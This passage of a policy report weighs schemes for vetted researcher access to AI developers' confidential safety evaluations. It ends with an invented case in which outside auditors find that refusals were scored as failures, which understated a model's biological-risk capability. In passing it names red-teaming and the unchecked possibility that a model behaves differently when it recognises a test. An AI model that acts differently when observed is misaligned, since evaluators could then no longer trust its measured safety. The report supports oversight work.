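### Who would get in, and what they would see

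The earliest proposal came while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), a briefing for the negotiators, called for vetted researcher access like that in the DSA. Approved researchers would inspect models, for example by red-teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses), and would get early access to new ones. Regulators would receive the developer's own capability tests. The institute also wanted a "safe harbour", a legal assurance that researchers who test in good faith won't face lawsuits or retaliation. The final Act gives researchers no such access.

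Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, criticised the omission and urged lawmakers to give outsiders access to data and models, at least for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Anyone could query such a system from outside, while vetted people would see more of how it works. Campaign groups and investigative journalists could apply too. The paper cites Wirecard, a German payments company where journalists exposed fraud that several audits had missed. Researchers would publish their results unless these contained trade secrets or other sensitive information.

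They also doubt that documents are enough. Researchers who studied an algorithm that Austria's employment service used to assess job seekers had to rely on documentation, which can leave it unclear how a system works. Any scheme that covers only written safety records could have the same problem.

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, comes closest to proposing access to assessment data. Harrington and Vermeulen looked at six developers and found that the companies decided which researchers to admit. They suggest that an independent body vet researchers and authorise access to models, data and documents, including internal evaluations. Researchers would work through a special interface, send queries, or use a terminal on the company's premises. Developers could take part voluntarily at first.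 If they wouldn't cooperate, Harrington and Vermeulen would consider a legal duty modelled on Article 40(4), which gives companies few grounds for refusing.

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, deals only with usage data, mainly chat logs. Nicholas wants to know which harms actually happen. When Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether the change prevented more misinformation than useful answers. Nicholas proposes that users donate their chats and that companies try out "clean rooms", where researchers can analyse logs without seeing the raw text. For donated chats, neutral outsiders would help approve projects, and the company couldn't veto a publication or stop researchers from showing the data to peer reviewers under suitable safeguards.

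Two proposals from 2026 concern the evidence behind safety claims in research. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sort that evidence into three tiers. Authors would publish any evidence that is harmless. Where publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel of five to seven people would read the evidence and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether it supports the claim. If the evidence is too dangerous to show even the panel, the authors would have to weaken the claim. They could mention the evidence as background, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

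Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a similar ladder, with one level giving vetted outsiders controlled access so they can try to replicate or break a result. A committee would have to justify each restriction in writing, and a public log would record who signed it and when they would reconsider it. In a small pilot, Navaie reviewed ten papers on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim.

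| Proposal | Who gets in | Who decides | What they see | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Vetted researchers | Left open | Models | Legal protection for good-faith testing |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Academics, campaign groups, journalists | Left to future law | Models and data | Published results, with exceptions for secrets |
| Harrington and Vermeulen | Public-interest researchers | An independent body | Models, internal evaluations, other documents, usage data | Secure interface or on-site terminal |
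| Nicholas | Researchers | The company, with neutral outsiders | Usage logs | No company veto on publication |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Mainly academics and staff of government AI institutes | The conference | Test materials behind a paper | Secure host, no copies, public statement |
| Navaie | Vetted replicators and red-teamers | A review committee | Sensitive materials behind a research claim | Public log, right of appeal |

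None of the six proposals expressly gives researchers the unredacted reports that developers file with regulators. Harrington and Vermeulen's list includes the internal evaluations behind such reports. The two 2026 schemes would show outsiders test materials, but a company could avoid the schemes by not presenting its safety claims as research. The NeurIPS panel's members would also judge only the claim under review, so the panel wouldn't help a scientist with a different question.

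Developers' trade groups have argued mostly about the experts whom the European Commission appoints under the AI Act, rather than about vetted researchers. One of these groups, BSA, prefers a secure environment under the developer's control, which would be compatible with a reading room for test records.

### Records that are dangerous to read

Other schemes protect users and firms by anonymising data, but this can't make assessment data safe. Removing names from viewing histories makes them safer to share, because much of the danger lies in knowing whose they are. A transcript in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen still contains that explanation after the names are removed.

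A scheme could instead separate out the hazardous parts of the record, because researchers can answer many questions without them. The scoring rules, the number of attempts and how the developer recruited its human experts would be of little use to an attacker, but errors in them can invalidate a whole evaluation.

Harrington and Vermeulen describe a method that would let researchers study more of the confidential data. The researcher writes her analysis on a mock system with invented data, and the developer runs her code on the real records and returns the results. She could count how many test runs crashed without reading any of them. The method is less useful for questions of judgement. A biologist, for example, has to read a model's laboratory instructions to decide whether they would work.

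Someone also has to decide which parts are hazardous, and a developer has reason to include too many. Navaie's committee would have to state who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether masking or controlled access would reduce it. It would also have to choose a level of disclosure and say when it would review the decision. A developer couldn't answer those questions honestly for a 400-page file as a whole, so it would have to answer them for each part.

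Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some records, such as live tests of whether a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, may be too sensitive to show even to a confidential panel. They would then require any claim that relies on those records to be narrowed. This rule is sensible, and a regulator could apply it to public safety claims as well as to conference papers.

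### Spies and leaks

A foreign intelligence service would want to know how a rival country's best model breaks into networks, and it could use a list of approved researchers to choose its targets. It could hack a university, or bribe or threaten a researcher.

To guard against leaks from their panel, Vishwarupe and colleagues would ban local copies, log every access and have an institution with experience of sensitive material host the review. These measures should work well against careless readers and deter disloyal ones, but they are weaker against a state prepared to spend years on one target.

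The scheme can still limit what a spy would gain. If researchers read the transcripts in a locked room and leave with only checked notes, there is no copy on a university network to steal. A researcher could remember little of a file with hundreds of transcripts, but might remember one valuable technique. Government testers and METR's staff already see confidential material, so the scheme should be judged by how much risk a few more readers would add.

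Whether to publish the names of researchers who get access is a harder choice. US statistical agencies publish them, and Navaie wants committee members to sign their decisions so that someone is accountable for each restriction. Vishwarupe and colleagues would have panel members sign with their role instead of their name, which gives a spy less information but makes it harder for outsiders to notice a conflict of interest. A scheme could publish researchers' names after their access has ended, when they can no longer retrieve anything from the file.

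### Experts with ties to developers

Few people can judge whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, and some of the best have worked for developers or taken their grants. Vishwarupe and colleagues would bar academics from review panels if they have had funding from a leading AI developer in the past 24 months. Panel members would also have to step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, held a significant stake in the organisation under review or had close family working there.

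Suppose 25 European biologists have the skills for one evaluation. If ten have recently received funding from an AI developer, and five others have written papers with staff of the company concerned, only ten have no such ties. Some of those ten may not have time.

Most of that loss comes from excluding people for ties to any developer. A rule that excluded people only for ties to the company under review would readmit a scientist with a recent grant from another developer. She would still have to be excluded while working for a competitor, because she would see a rival's secrets. When skills are scarce, Vishwarupe and colleagues would let industry researchers advise the panel without a vote and require the panel to record their advice.

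The objection also assumes that the person best able to interpret the data is always someone close to the industry. Hartmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that expert auditors can overlook how a system affects marginalised communities. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, OpenAI acknowledged that the outside experts who tested GPT-4 before its release were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. If a model refuses harmful requests less reliably in Swahili, a linguist with no ties to any developer may notice it first.

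### Approval that takes longer than a model lasts

A coordinator under the DSA has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide on one application. A developer that released four models every seven weeks would release about nine more in that time. Even 16 weeks seems optimistic, since the DSA's first year ended without a known approval.

Much of the delay is avoidable. A scheme could check a researcher's background once and let her reuse that clearance for later projects, as US statistical agencies do. Harrington and Vermeulen go further and suggest giving some researchers continuing access for monitoring. A biologist approved to follow one developer's tests for two years would apply once and read each new evaluation as it arrived. Reviews needn't be slow either, since METR finished its reviews of Anthropic's reports within four to ten weeks.

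An evaluation can also matter after its model is no longer in use. If a developer uses the same tasks and scoring rules for its next model, an error in the first evaluation will probably recur in the second. One evaluation may support several later releases, because the EU's code lets developers skip external tests of similarly safe models.

Neither reply helps someone who wants to stop a dangerous release. Regulators and evaluators who see the model beforehand would have to do that.

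### Findings that nobody else can check

If an approved biologist reads a developer's confidential assessment and reports that its conclusion is sound, people who had to trust the company now have to trust her. Hartmann and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which an outside auditor picks whichever measure makes a system look harmful. They reply that other researchers could quickly test the claim. That is a good answer for a public chatbot, but researchers who can't read a confidential assessment can't check what the biologist says about it.

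Confidential reviewers can at least publish the weaknesses they find. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which researchers claim that a model stays below a set level of help with weapons of mass destruction. The claim rests on 2,400 test prompts that only the panel can see. The panel finds it adequately supported but publishes three weaknesses:

- The AI system that graded the answers disagreed with most human graders on about 8 per cent of a sample of 200.
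- The testers had not tried the model as an agent, with tools and several steps.
- Nobody had checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

A reader of that statement can see how the evaluation might be wrong, even though she can't rerun it. If the 8 per cent held throughout, about 190 grades would be open to dispute, which matters a great deal if the score was close to the limit. She also knows not to rely on the result for a version of the model that works as an agent.

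Having someone else read the same data would help more. In the same example, other qualified researchers can apply to see the prompts. Nicholas wants peer reviewers to see usage data, but the DSA's confidentiality rules prevent them from seeing platform data. A law on assessment data could let a journal's reviewers apply for the same clearance as the authors. If two teams with opposite views on AI risk read the same file and agreed about it, outsiders would have good reason to believe them.

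### Unpaid work

Hartmann and colleagues also report that the AI Now Institute, a research group, worries that outside audits shift responsibility from companies to researchers and affected communities who may lack the money for it. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each confidential review would take 40 to 60 hours of panel members' time. An academic reading a developer's full file to answer her own question would probably need longer.

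Hartmann and colleagues reply that researchers' audits should supplement the work of regulators and companies, and that the audits need proper funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed charging large developers a fee to fund the AI Office. A similar fee could pay for vetting, a secure room and the researchers' time, provided developers had no say in who received the money.

### How Britain could design its own scheme

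The United Kingdom has the legal power to create a researcher access scheme for online services and can learn from the DSA's difficulties before it does. Section 125 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Information for research about online safety matters*, allows the government to make regulations that give researchers access to information from these services. The section has been fully in force since 20 August 2025. According to Clifford Chance's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025), the regulations are to set the criteria, the application procedure and the rules for handling information. The government must consult before making the regulations.

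Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services* describes several options, including two ways to run a compulsory scheme. The services could accredit researchers and provide the data themselves, while a regulator enforces the services' duties. Alternatively, an independent intermediary could accredit researchers and provide secure access.

A taskforce of academics and policy specialists, set up by the public research programme Smart Data Research UK, preferred the intermediary. *Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarises its conclusions of September 2026. The taskforce recommends clearer rules for collecting public posts, better ways for people to donate their own data, and an intermediary with a basis in statute. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), by the taskforce report's lead author, proposes building the intermediary in stages.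 The legal and governance arrangements would come before the technology, and researchers would help with the design.

A British scheme would probably keep the central idea of Article 40, which is to give researchers a legal right to request data so that they don't have to rely on the company's goodwill. Smart Data Research UK's *Written evidence to the House of Commons Science Innovation and Technology Committee* (2026) asked for a request procedure "similar to provisions under the EU Digital Services Act". The main change would be to have one specialist body handle accreditation and access. The EU has a coordinator in each country, and the one in Dublin does most of the work. Smart Data Research UK also proposed a secure repository for the most sensitive platform data, so that researchers wouldn't have to negotiate with each company.

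A repository suits social media data better than AI test records, because it would gather several developers' most dangerous transcripts in one place. Another of Ofcom's models is a "notice to service" intermediary, which would approve a request and notify the company to provide the data. Under this model, AI transcripts could stay with each developer.

The taskforce's other two routes also have counterparts in AI. Researchers can test released chatbots from outside, and users can donate their chats. A researcher who can answer her question in either of these ways shouldn't have to apply for access to confidential records.

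The existing British power is for research into online safety, so Parliament would very likely need to pass a new law to cover a developer's internal tests for weapons risks. Parliament should expect opposition. Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, an industry commentary, calls the present power "potentially very broad" and the implementation of the DSA's rules "fraught". A new law could answer the first objection by listing the records it covers, such as evaluation results, transcripts, methods and release decisions.

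Harrington and Vermeulen suggest government AI institutes as possible hosts because the institutes know how to evaluate models. But the UK AI Security Institute still gets models only when developers agree, and Anthropic withheld one from it in 2026. If the institute also ordered developers to admit academics, it could damage the relationships its own testing depends on. It would be safer for the institute to advise on the science and a separate body to make the decisions.

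### One request from application to publication

The following illustrative design combines elements of existing schemes and proposals. The invented Stockholm biosecurity team's request for ChatGPT's full biological-risk evaluation would very probably fail under the DSA. Here the team applies instead to an imaginary developer under an imaginary law on assessment data.

The developer gave its model 300 laboratory-planning tasks, three times each, with the safeguards off. It reports success in 270 of the 900 runs, or 30 per cent. It had decided beforehand that a success rate below a third was acceptable. The team wants to know whether the test understated what the model could do.

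| Element | Rule in the illustration | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | An independent intermediary decides and can order the developer to give access | UK taskforce, as Gardener summarises it; Article 40 of the DSA |
| Scientific advice | Specialists from a government institute advise the intermediary | Adapted from Harrington and Vermeulen |
| Vetting | One security check covers two years of projects; no recent funding from, or papers with, this developer; criminal penalties for leaks | US statistical agencies; Vishwarupe and colleagues, narrowed to one company; the two-year period is invented |
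| Lower tier | Scores, scoring rules and the release memo, with hazardous passages masked, over a secure connection | Tiers adapted from Navaie; secure connection from the DSA |
| Controlled tier | Tasks and transcripts, in the reading room only | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Closed tier | No outside reader, but the team's code can run on the records | Vishwarupe and colleagues; code method from Harrington and Vermeulen |
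| Place | A room at the developer's European office, which the intermediary runs; no devices or copies | On-site access from Harrington and Vermeulen; device ban from US data rooms; intermediary's control is invented |
| Deadlines | Four weeks to decide, two for disputes, two for the output check | Invented |
| Disputes | The developer may object on the DSA's grounds or on public safety, and must offer an alternative; at least half of the appeal panel is new to the case | DSA; appeal panel from Navaie; public safety ground is invented |
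| Output check | The intermediary removes hazards, ways around safeguards and trade secrets, but not the developer's name or an unfavourable finding | Adapted from US data rooms and Charnock and colleagues |
| Publication | Free to read, with a list of what the team couldn't see; no company veto | DSA; Vishwarupe and colleagues; Nicholas |
| Later checks | Peer reviewers and other teams can apply to read the same records | Nicholas; Vishwarupe and colleagues |
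| Cost | A fee on large developers | Adapted from the Ada Lovelace Institute |

The team members have already passed the security check, so the intermediary only needs to examine the project. It approves the request after four weeks. The developer accepts most of the request but objects to two parts, because the release memo contains figures on computing power and 20 of the tasks together describe a complete route to a weapon.

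The team starts on the undisputed records while an appeal panel considers the objections. Two weeks later, the panel lets the developer mask the computing figures, which the team doesn't need, and puts the 20 tasks in the closed tier. The team can read everything else in the memo, including an objection from a staff member who thought the test was too easy to fail.

In the reading room, the team takes a random sample of 60 transcripts from the controlled tier. In nine, the model refused to answer, and the graders recorded each refusal as a failure. A model can refuse because of its training even when the developer has switched off the separate filters, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

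Nine transcripts are too few for a firm estimate, so the team writes a program that recognises refusals and tests it on invented transcripts. The intermediary runs the program on all 900 real transcripts, including those from the closed tier, and returns only the number of refusals, 126. With those excluded, the model succeeded in 270 of 774 runs, or 35 per cent, which is above the developer's own limit. This figure is still an estimate, because nobody knows how the model would have done on the tasks it refused.

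The team finishes reading nine weeks after it applied. During the two-week output check, a biologist from the government institute removes a table of the tasks the model did best, since an attacker could use it to work out what to ask. The developer can point out factual errors during that time. It would prefer to keep the 35 per cent figure out of the paper, but the rules don't allow the intermediary to remove it.

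The paper appears in the eleventh week. It names the developer, explains the scoring mistake and states that no outsider has read 20 of the tasks. If this developer released four models every seven weeks, it would have released about six newer ones by then. The team's security clearance is still valid, so it can apply to find out whether the developer scored those models the same way.
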